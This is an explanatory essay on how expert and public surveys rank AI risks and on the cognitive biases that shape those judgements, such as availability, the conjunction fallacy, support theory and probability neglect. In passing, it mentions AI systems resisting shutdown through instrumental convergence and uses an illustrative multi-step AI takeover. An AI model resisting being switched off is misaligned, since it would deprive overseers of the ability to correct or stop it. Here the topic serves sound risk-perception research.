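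Under Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the reader Vasco Grilo raised a similar question about the whole study, asking how much the probabilities would change if the survey covered every cause of these harms, with or without AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the dangers, and people might associate it with them only because it is becoming part of almost everything. We can't tell from the study, because the experts did not estimate the same harms for a world without AI. The answer could affect the ranking, since fraud and propaganda were common before AI, while AI systems that pursue their own goals did not exist.

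### AI in the World Economic Forum's survey

Each year, the World Economic Forum surveys people in business, government, universities and civil society about global risks. Respondents are not mainly AI specialists, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is one of 33 risks on the list. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, respondents answered both a likelihood question and a severity question in August and September 2025.

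The World Economic Forum first asked respondents to choose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". It received 1,302 answers. Respondents then rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. At least 1,105 people rated one or more risks. The results for AI were 8th place as the most likely crisis, 30th by two-year severity and 5th by ten-year severity. Some other risks also changed places by a large margin:

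| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Two-year severity | Ten-year severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Societal polarisation | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Economic downturn | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Inequality | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13 | 24 | 3 |

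(Geoeconomic confrontation means the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar economic weapons between states.)

AI's move from 30th to 5th is the easiest to interpret because largely the same people used the same scale and the same definition of severity, and only the period changed. The change in time horizon therefore explains most of the rise. Biodiversity loss rose almost as far, from 26th to 2nd, so the effect is not specific to AI.

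However, respondents may not have understood the ten-year question as covering the whole decade. Any harm in the next two years also falls within the next ten, so total harm over ten years can't be smaller. Yet the severity score for geoeconomic confrontation was lower over ten years than over two. Respondents were probably rating how bad each risk would be around 2036, in which case the two scores describe different moments rather than totals over different periods.

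The gap between 8th and 30th is harder to explain because three things changed at once. The question changed from likelihood to severity, the period from one year to two, and the format from choosing one risk to rating them all. The survey can't show how much each change contributed.

The question format alone could account for much of the gap. Only 4% of respondents, roughly 50 people, chose AI as the most likely crisis, while an equal split among all 33 risks would have given each 3%. Geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict between states together took 32%, leaving such small shares for the rest that a few dozen people were enough to put AI in the top ten. Those people have much less influence on an average that also includes everyone who gave AI a low score. Critical change to Earth systems followed the same pattern as AI, falling from 13th to 24th and then rising to 3rd.

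The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI risks as relatively distant, or counted them as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation fits AI's higher ranking over ten years but doesn't explain why AI came 8th for 2026, unless a minority saw the danger as much closer than most respondents did. The second has some support in the list, where misinformation came second over two years, because someone who expects AI-generated propaganda to cause a crisis can rate misinformation high and AI low.

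The severity question asked about "likely impact", so some respondents may also have given lower ratings to risks they thought probably wouldn't happen. Their severity ratings would then already include likelihood.

### When the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately

Until its 2021 report, the Forum asked respondents to rate every risk twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once for its likelihood over the next ten years and once for its impact. It then plotted the averages on a chart with one axis for each. The chart made the difference between likelihood and severity easy to see because both ratings used the same period and format.

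The 2020 report, based on a survey in autumn 2019, ranked weapons of mass destruction second by impact and infectious diseases tenth, but listed neither among the ten most likely risks. A year later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, infectious diseases rose to first by impact and fourth by likelihood. Weapons of mass destruction ranked third by impact and remained outside the top ten by likelihood.

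Respondents continued to see weapons of mass destruction as very harmful but comparatively unlikely, and those two ratings are consistent. The higher likelihood rating for infectious diseases was also reasonable, since a pandemic was already under way and serious harm within ten years was certain. The nine-place rise in their impact ranking is harder to explain, because people knew before 2020 that pandemics could kill millions. A vivid recent example may have affected the ratings, but respondents had also learned how much economic and social disruption a pandemic could cause.

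The Forum replaced this method in its next survey, in September and October 2021. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), respondents chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by severity. The Forum explained that ranking would let people answer with more confidence than a scale from 1 to 5. It gave no specific reason for dropping the separate likelihood ratings. The closest replacement was a question about whether each risk would become a critical threat within two years, in two to five years, or in five to ten.

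The Forum also changed the meaning of severity. In 2021, it defined the most severe risk as the one with "the potential to yield the most damage", which invites respondents to consider the worst case. The 2026 report's "likely impact" directs them to what they expect. By then, the Forum had also returned to a rating scale, now from 1 to 7. Infectious diseases ranked 27th by two-year severity in the 2026 report, but the survey had changed so much that their fall from first place can't be attributed to changing opinions alone.

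### Concern and extinction in the AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked AI researchers about both everyday and extreme dangers. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, so they were experts on the technology but not necessarily on its risks.

In one question, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

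The researchers also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. This is consistent with the high level of concern about deepfakes, which are far more likely to cause harm, though the harm would be far less severe. The two results can't be combined into one ranking, because concern about deepfakes was measured as a share of people and extinction risk as a probability.

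Even the extinction estimate depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Those outcomes can't be more likely from this one cause than from all AI-related causes combined. Because the groups were random, differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Mentioning loss of control probably made some respondents think of a danger they had overlooked, or take it more seriously.

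## How ease of imagining affects judgements of likelihood

AI Impacts obtained higher estimates when it mentioned loss of control. This resembles an effect that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, in which people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples of it or picture it happening. If experts judge AI risks this way, a risk can rise in a likelihood ranking because it is easy to imagine, even without new evidence.

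### From ease to probability

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes how people judge how common something is. They usually can't count the cases, so they start searching memory for examples and take the ease of recall as a sign of how common the thing is. This often works, because people usually remember common things more easily than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

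People can judge quickly and accurately how easily examples will come to mind, without completing the search for them. In one experiment, participants had seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across 16 sets of letters, the average guesses had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of words people actually produced. The errors come from treating ease of recall as a measure of frequency.

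Two other experiments show such errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In the other experiment, people heard lists naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

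Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has never happened, and so people have no examples to recall, they try to construct a scenario, a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a convincing story comes to mind and almost impossible if none does. They expected these stories to be simple, with few things changing at once. They also expected one compelling story to make others harder to think of, and people in a conflict to tend to imagine that their opponent's strategy stays fixed. Someone thinking about a dangerous AI system could make that last mistake by imagining that it does nothing while its operators switch it off.

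The paper proposed this account of scenarios, but its ten experiments were all about things that can be counted, such as words and names. They are therefore only indirect evidence about how people judge the likelihood of unprecedented disasters.

### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same errors in judgements of real dangers. In one experiment, they told 40 people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the annual deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of the results:

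| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All cancers | 328,000 | 47,523 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.)

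Participants wrongly judged that tornadoes killed more people than lightning, floods more than asthma, homicide more than diabetes, and cancer more than heart disease. In general, they overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. But tornadoes and lightning killed almost the same number of people, so rarity can't explain why the estimate for tornadoes was five times as high. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that dramatic deaths were easier to remember and imagine, and that the news made this worse. The Oregon newspaper they checked reported almost ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide killed more people.

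For a second group, the reference point was instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year. This group gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, but the two groups' average estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. The reference point greatly changed the estimates but barely affected their order. Similarly, the probabilities from an AI survey could be far too high or too low while the ranking of risks stayed much the same.

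Warning people about how publicity and vivid images can mislead them did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new participants 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked for better ones. Participants who also read an explanation of these effects improved on the earlier answer 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not read it.

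### Do dramatic deaths really seem more common?

Later studies cast doubt on part of this account. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, collected new data in Germany on the same causes of death. They pointed out that "availability" can mean either how many cases a person recalls or how easy recall feels, and tested the two separately.

Researchers in a German study asked 40 people how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. These counts followed the national death rates fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and predicted which of two causes other participants would consider deadlier. The researchers also measured how easily a risk comes to mind, using how often newspapers mentioned it and how quickly people recognised its name. These measures predicted people's choices less well overall,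 although newspaper mentions did well for types of cancer. Recalling cases is therefore often a sensible way to judge frequency, and participants who compared two causes chose the deadlier one 71% of the time.

Hertwig and colleagues also questioned whether overestimating rare causes is a bias. Random errors can produce the same pattern, because they make extreme values look closer to the average than they are. When the researchers instead predicted actual deaths from people's estimates, the pattern reversed, as one would expect if much of the error was random. Estimates of very rare events also have more room to be too high than too low, since they can't go below zero. The same is true of an expert's estimate that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so an average of such estimates can be too high even if nobody finds the scenario especially vivid.

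Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with the German data and a Swiss study. He classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, then compared their ranks by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates. The media gave too much attention to dramatic causes in all three countries. However, people overestimated those causes relative to the others only in the 1978 data. Across the three studies, the evidence favoured no such bias by about seven to one. (Comparing ranks can miss errors that change the size of an estimate without changing the order, as Pachur acknowledges.)

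In Pachur's analysis, people's estimates of likelihood followed the deaths they could recall from their own social circle and had little to do with media coverage. He suggests that people may discount examples they know come from the news. This makes it harder to attribute experts' rankings of AI risks to news coverage.

But this defence is weaker for events outside people's personal experience. In a second German experiment, on cancers and infectious diseases, participants knew so few cases that their recollections favoured one disease over the other in only 24% of pairs. Nobody knows anyone who died in an AI catastrophe, so an expert asked about one has to rely on something else, such as theory, comparisons with other technologies or an imagined scenario.

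### Imagining an event that has not happened

Experiments on imagined events are closer to the problem AI experts face. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, although the exercise gave neither group new information about the campaigns.

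Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Imagining the hard symptoms had the opposite effect. These students apparently took their difficulty in picturing the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

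The second result matters for surveys in which experts describe how a disaster would happen before estimating its probability. Describing it first could raise estimates for an engineered pandemic, which has a familiar sequence of release, spread and deaths, and lower them for a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, which has no obvious starting point. The difference in estimates might reflect only how easy each scenario is to imagine.

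Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the example of planning an expedition. The trip can seem extremely dangerous if the planners vividly describe many possible difficulties, even though these may be unlikely. The planners may also underestimate the danger if some risks are hard to imagine or never occur to them. Both errors could affect the same survey, leading respondents to overestimate the likelihood of some AI risks and underestimate that of others.

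### When added detail makes a story seem more likely

An event that must meet an extra condition can't be more probable than the same event without it:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman named the fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which reports their test of it on 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made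 the story easier to believe.

Critics argue that some versions of the fallacy come from misunderstanding. A person who sees "A" next to "A and B" may take "A" to mean "A without B", which can be less likely than "A and B". That can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version. The wording of a question still affects how often people make the error. In another experiment in the 1983 paper, 65% of participants made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 would fit each description.

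"A terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, which kills more than a million people by 2035" can't be more probable than "AI causes more than a million deaths by 2035", because it is one way that could happen. But a respondent who finds it hard to think of any way AI could kill a million people may give the terrorist scenario a higher probability. The AI Impacts estimates show the same pattern, with a higher figure for loss of control alone than for the broader outcome that includes it.

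Stories with many steps create a related problem. Suppose an AI takeover requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is likely, but the chance of all five is only 33%. Now suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2% chance. Each looks negligible, but the chance that at least one happens is 18%.

People tend to overrate the chance that every one of several events will happen and underrate the chance that at least one will. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper describes an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. They preferred a bet that required seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance (48% overall), to a simple bet with a 50% chance. They also preferred the simple bet to one that required at least one success in seven tries, each with a 10% chance (52% overall),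 so they ranked the bets in reverse order of probability. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the chance of a single step and adjust it too little, which can happen even without a vivid story.

### Splitting one risk into several

Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation for how descriptions affect probabilities in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability that A is true, as opposed to B, is

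P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Naming the possibilities that make up an event can make it seem more likely, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more prominent. When Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, with average answers of 22%, 18% and 33%. These add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths.

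A similar split could change the results of an AI survey. Suppose a survey asks for the main cause of the deadliest AI disaster before 2050, and that misuse by people has a support of 4 while all other causes together have a support of 6. Misuse then has a probability of 40%. Another version splits misuse into three items. The alternative to each item now has a support of 7, because it also covers the other two kinds of misuse.

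| Survey item | Support for the item | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, as one item | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Engineered viruses | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Other misuse | 1.5 | 7 | 18% |

The three parts add up to 62%, compared with 40% for misuse as a whole. A disaster has only one main cause, so the two totals should be equal.

Splitting a risk into parts can raise its total estimated probability but lower the rank of each item. If accidents have a probability of 30%, they rank below misuse as a single item but above each of its three parts. A reader who adds up the parts will probably overestimate misuse, while a reader who looks only at the top of the list may overlook it. This problem can affect lists like the Delphi study's, which has three entries on misinformation. However, those entries can overlap, so their probabilities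 can add up to more than the probability of at least one of them occurring, even if every estimate is correct.

Listing examples of a category can lower its judged probability as well as raise it. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that people gave a category a lower probability when the listed examples were unusual. Mentioning only far-fetched kinds of AI misuse might therefore make misuse in general seem less likely.

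The number of answer options can also affect probability estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to start by dividing probability equally among the options and then adjust too little. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. In the Delphi study, dividing points equally among the five levels of harm would give catastrophe 20%, not far from the experts' averages for most of the top five risks by severity. This could be a coincidence, and the experts clearly didn't divide their points equally. Researchers could test whether the number of levels matters by randomly giving experts a scale with either one or two levels above a million deaths.

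### The neglected "other" category

Even a long list leaves something out, and people tend not to notice how much. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fuel system fault, with a final category for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to that category.

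Other people saw a diagram with three of the named causes removed. Those causes had received about 39% of the probability in the full version and now belonged under "all other problems". That category should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People spread most of the missing probability over the causes they could still see. Experienced mechanics, like the students, failed to allow for the missing causes.

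If a survey on AI disasters offered only bioweapons, cyberattacks and "other", few respondents would probably raise their estimate for "other" enough to account for power grid failures. The category is even harder to judge for AI disasters than for car faults, because a mechanic can at least remember the causes missing from a list, while some causes of AI disasters may be failures that nobody has thought of yet.

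### Familiar, fictional and gradual AI risks

Fraud, deepfakes and biased decisions have already harmed people, so an expert can recall cases. These cases are also evidence that such harms are likely, so it is reasonable to put the harms near the top of a likelihood ranking, whether or not recall played a part in the judgement. Recall is more likely to mislead when a question specifies a high harm threshold, because many examples of small frauds are weak evidence of the chance of a fraud that causes $100 billion in damage.

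Past cases can also make people underestimate the worst that could happen. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper cites research on people living on flood plains, who seemed unable to imagine floods larger than any they had experienced. An expert who has seen AI systems cause only limited accidents could make the same mistake.

Fiction can make an event easy to imagine even if it has never happened. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely for a while. Stories about machines that turn against people are at least as familiar, so loss of control may be easier to picture than its lack of precedent would suggest. These stories could also lead some experts to dismiss the risk because they associate it with films.

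Gradual harms often lack both recorded disasters and famous stories. If this makes them harder to picture than security disasters, as Saeri and colleagues suspected, the Delphi study's likelihood estimates would be higher for weapons and cyberattacks than for risks such as growing inequality. But security disasters could actually be more likely to reach the catastrophic level, and the survey results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

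*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more than catastrophe did.

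Making a risk more prominent can therefore raise concern about it without changing which risk comes first. The question format may also matter. People who rate each risk separately can become more worried about one without becoming less worried about another, but people who can choose only three risks must drop one to add a newly prominent one.

### Evidence from AI experts

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. Forecasters, mechanics and decision analysts made similar errors in their own fields, so expertise in AI probably doesn't fully protect people from them. Direct evidence on AI experts is limited. The AI Impacts result shows that wording can affect AI researchers' estimates. It doesn't establish that ease of imagining was the reason, because the mention of loss of control may also have reminded the researchers of relevant arguments.

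*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of a vivid scenario. It surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. One text was an emotionally powerful account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

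Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts' effects. Some participants distrusted the dramatic style, and one criticised a text for "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Their distrust fits Pachur's suggestion that people can discount vivid material when they doubt its source. But only 87 participants reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured agreement with general statements, so an expert could have raised a probability estimate from 2% to 4% without changing any answers.

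Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Participants who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

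Field suggests that unfamiliarity with this research may explain some of the scepticism about AI risk. Knowing about instrumental convergence could make a catastrophe easier to imagine, because it gives a reason why a system built for a harmless purpose might resist being shut down. Experts could also change their estimates simply because the argument is good. Or worry could come first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign experts to read either the general argument or a detailed story based on it, then ask how easily they can picture the disaster and how likely they think it is. If the story raised the estimates more than the argument did, without adding any evidence, ease of imagining would be the most likely reason.

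## How people judge severity, and how severity affects likelihood

Events can eventually show whether a likelihood estimate was any good, but they can't show which number on a scale from 1 to 7 is the correct severity rating for a million deaths. The rater has to turn a quantity into a judgement. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuation by calculation, in which the size of something has a fairly constant influence on its value, from valuation by feeling, in which size matters much less. A person who goes by feeling may be horrified by a disaster that would kill people, but only slightly more horrified by one that would kill a hundred times as many.

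### Concern grows more slowly than the harm

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before reducing that risk should be society's very highest priority. A randomly chosen group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% among people who had not considered the city.

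The comparison made the scale of extinction easier to see, but the answers still reflected far too little of it. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Suppose someone would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain. If that person cared only about expected deaths, they should give extinction the same priority at a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.0125%). The median answer of 9.5% is 760 times as high.

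People can have good reasons to depart from this calculation, such as a stronger duty to help those already suffering. Some may also have thought that the city's destruction should not come first even if it were certain, but they couldn't express this because the scale stopped at 100%. Still, people's priorities don't seem to follow their answers closely. When both groups divided limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and homelessness, the group with the lower threshold did not give extinction significantly higher priority.

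Because severity ratings rise this slowly, very large harms get similar scores. A disaster that kills ten million people and one that kills a billion may both score near the top of the scale, so small differences in wording or feeling can decide which ranks higher.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s and 1980s, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate many hazards for qualities other than the number of deaths. The ratings formed two main groups: dread (a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and a high chance that an accident would be fatal) and unfamiliarity (newness, delayed effects and dangers that people can't observe). Among lay people, these qualities predicted perceived risk better than expected deaths did, and dread was the stronger predictor.

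In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concludes that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk and that the law should follow statistical evidence instead. But giving weight to dread isn't always a mistake, because annual death counts don't show whether people chose the risk or how bad a disastrous year could be.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies these ideas to AI, which it describes as very new and hard to control, unlike the familiar dangers of traffic. On this account, people should consider AI riskier than driving even if both were expected to kill the same number of people. Among AI risks, loss of control should seem worse than fraud for the same reason.

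### Strong feelings and small probabilities

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether people respond to probability differently when an outcome stirs strong feelings. They asked people what they would pay to avoid an experiment that might give them an electric shock or, in another version, cost them $20. They told some people the chance was 1% and others that it was 99%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that the median offer to avoid the shock was $7 at a 1% chance and only $10 at 99%. For the $20 penalty, people offered 18 times as much at the higher chance.

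Rottenstreich and Hsee also found a rank reversal. People preferred the less emotional of two prizes when they were certain to receive their choice, but the more emotional one when the chance of winning was low. A ranking of risks by concern might change in the same way if all the risks became less likely by the same proportion.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed a formula for the weight w that people give to a probability p when they make decisions:

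w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people give each chance a weight equal to its probability. With a lower γ, they give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. The denominator is the same for 1% and 99%, so the weight of a 99% chance is 99^γ times the weight of a 1% chance. If payments are proportional to these weights, the offers for the $20 penalty imply a γ of about 0.63, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.69 for financial losses. The offers for the shock imply a γ of about 0.08, which would mean that people barely distinguish an unlikely shock from an almost certain one.

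Later research casts doubt on so large a difference. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries that carried a chance of real shocks, and the estimates for the formula were similar to those from earlier studies of money. The extreme result may therefore depend on asking people to name a price instead of making a choice. *Valuing Money and Things* suggests another explanation, that people find it hard to combine a probability with any outcome that isn't a number, emotional or not. They can easily work out 1% of $20 but not 1% of a shock. The end of democracy is both frightening and hard to express as a number, so whether the cause is emotion or the lack of a number, we would expect people to respond too little to its probability.

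When a risk provokes strong emotions, people focus on the bad outcome and neglect how unlikely it is, a tendency Sunstein (2002) names in *Probability Neglect*. In one experiment he cites, on arsenic in drinking water, researchers described the resulting cancer vividly, and people offered about as much to remove a small risk as to remove one ten times larger. Sunstein wants institutions that limit policies based on unfounded fears, but adds that governments could use the same tendency to draw attention to risks that deserve more concern.

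Probability neglect can occur even when people know the probability. People who offered $7 to avoid the shock knew that its chance was 1%. Similarly, an expert could accurately estimate the likelihood of an AI disaster and then largely ignore that estimate when choosing which risks concern them most.

### Extinction compared with near-extinction

People's judgments of severity can depend as much on what the question brings to mind as on the number of deaths. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those people then said which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second as finding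 extinction "uniquely bad".

They gave different versions of the question to random groups in samples of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States:

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| No further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children, without killing them | 47% | 29% |
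| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a long and extremely happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

(The increase for infertility was not statistically significant in the United States.)

The majority answer without a prompt makes sense if people count deaths, because killing 80% of humanity causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20%. The zebra and infertility versions probably made people focus less on the victims' suffering and more on the loss of the species.

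The happy future is a new assumption that makes extinction worse for anyone who values the lives of future people. The reminder mostly told people what they could have worked out themselves, that humanity might have a long future unless it died out, but it still roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. People who work on reducing existential risks consistently found it uniquely bad. A severity question that doesn't specify whether to count future generations may therefore get different answers from specialists and the public, even if they agree about the number of deaths.

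### Rating a harm alone or beside others

Hsee's work on evaluability explains why people can give a harm one score when they rate it alone and another when they rate it beside other harms. Some features are hard to judge without a comparison. In one experiment, Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the undamaged one offered more, because a torn cover is obviously bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

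The number of deaths in a disaster is often hard to judge on its own. A respondent who rates a single AI risk can easily tell whether it feels frightening, but may not know whether 50,000 deaths should get a severity rating of 5 or 6. The difference in scale is hard to miss when the same page also describes a disaster that kills five million people.

Comparison can also lower a risk's priority. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American surveys, 62.7% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, people ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The surveys had different participants and question formats, so comparison may explain only part of this gap.

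### When a worse outcome seems more likely

When people have to judge a probability themselves, the severity of the outcome can influence their answer.

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, studied how people understand phrases such as "slight chance". In one of their experiments, described by Patt and Schrag (2003) in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people judged what numerical probability a doctor meant by the same phrase when talking about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. People tended to give higher numbers for more severe conditions. Their answers also depended on how common they thought a condition was, but severity and perceived frequency together did not explain all the differences between contexts.

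Weber and Hilton suggested that worry about a severe outcome draws people's attention to higher probabilities. Another possible explanation is that listeners adjust for how they expect speakers to describe bad news. Doctors may soften it, so a patient who hears that cancer is "possible" could reasonably suspect that the doctor thinks it is likely. A listener who expects the speaker to exaggerate serious dangers could reasonably infer a lower probability instead, and Patt and Schrag's own results pointed in that direction.

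These experiments concern how people interpret someone else's words. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, removed that ambiguity by showing people the probability in a clear visual form and asking them to estimate it. When someone could act to prevent the event, people still gave higher estimates if its consequences were extremely bad than if they were fairly neutral. Harris and colleagues attribute this to underestimates being more harmful than overestimates when an event is very bad. They found less support for the idea that badness itself distorts probability estimates.

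The unequal costs are easy to see with a flood. If a town overestimates the danger, it wastes money on barriers, but if it underestimates the danger, people may drown. Suppose that the cost of an error is proportional to its size, and that underestimating a probability costs k times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. The estimate q with the lowest expected cost satisfies

F(q) = k / (k + 1)

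where F(q) is how confident the person is that the true probability is no higher than q. Take an expert who thinks the chance of an AI disaster could be anything from 0% to 10%, with every value equally plausible. If both errors cost the same, k is 1 and the best estimate is 5%. If underestimating costs nine times as much, the best estimate rises to 9%, even though the expert's beliefs haven't changed.

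An estimate of 9% may be a sensible basis for deciding how cautious to be. But if a researcher multiplies it by the number of deaths, severity is counted twice, because it has already raised the estimate. The expected harm is then 80% higher than with the 5% estimate.

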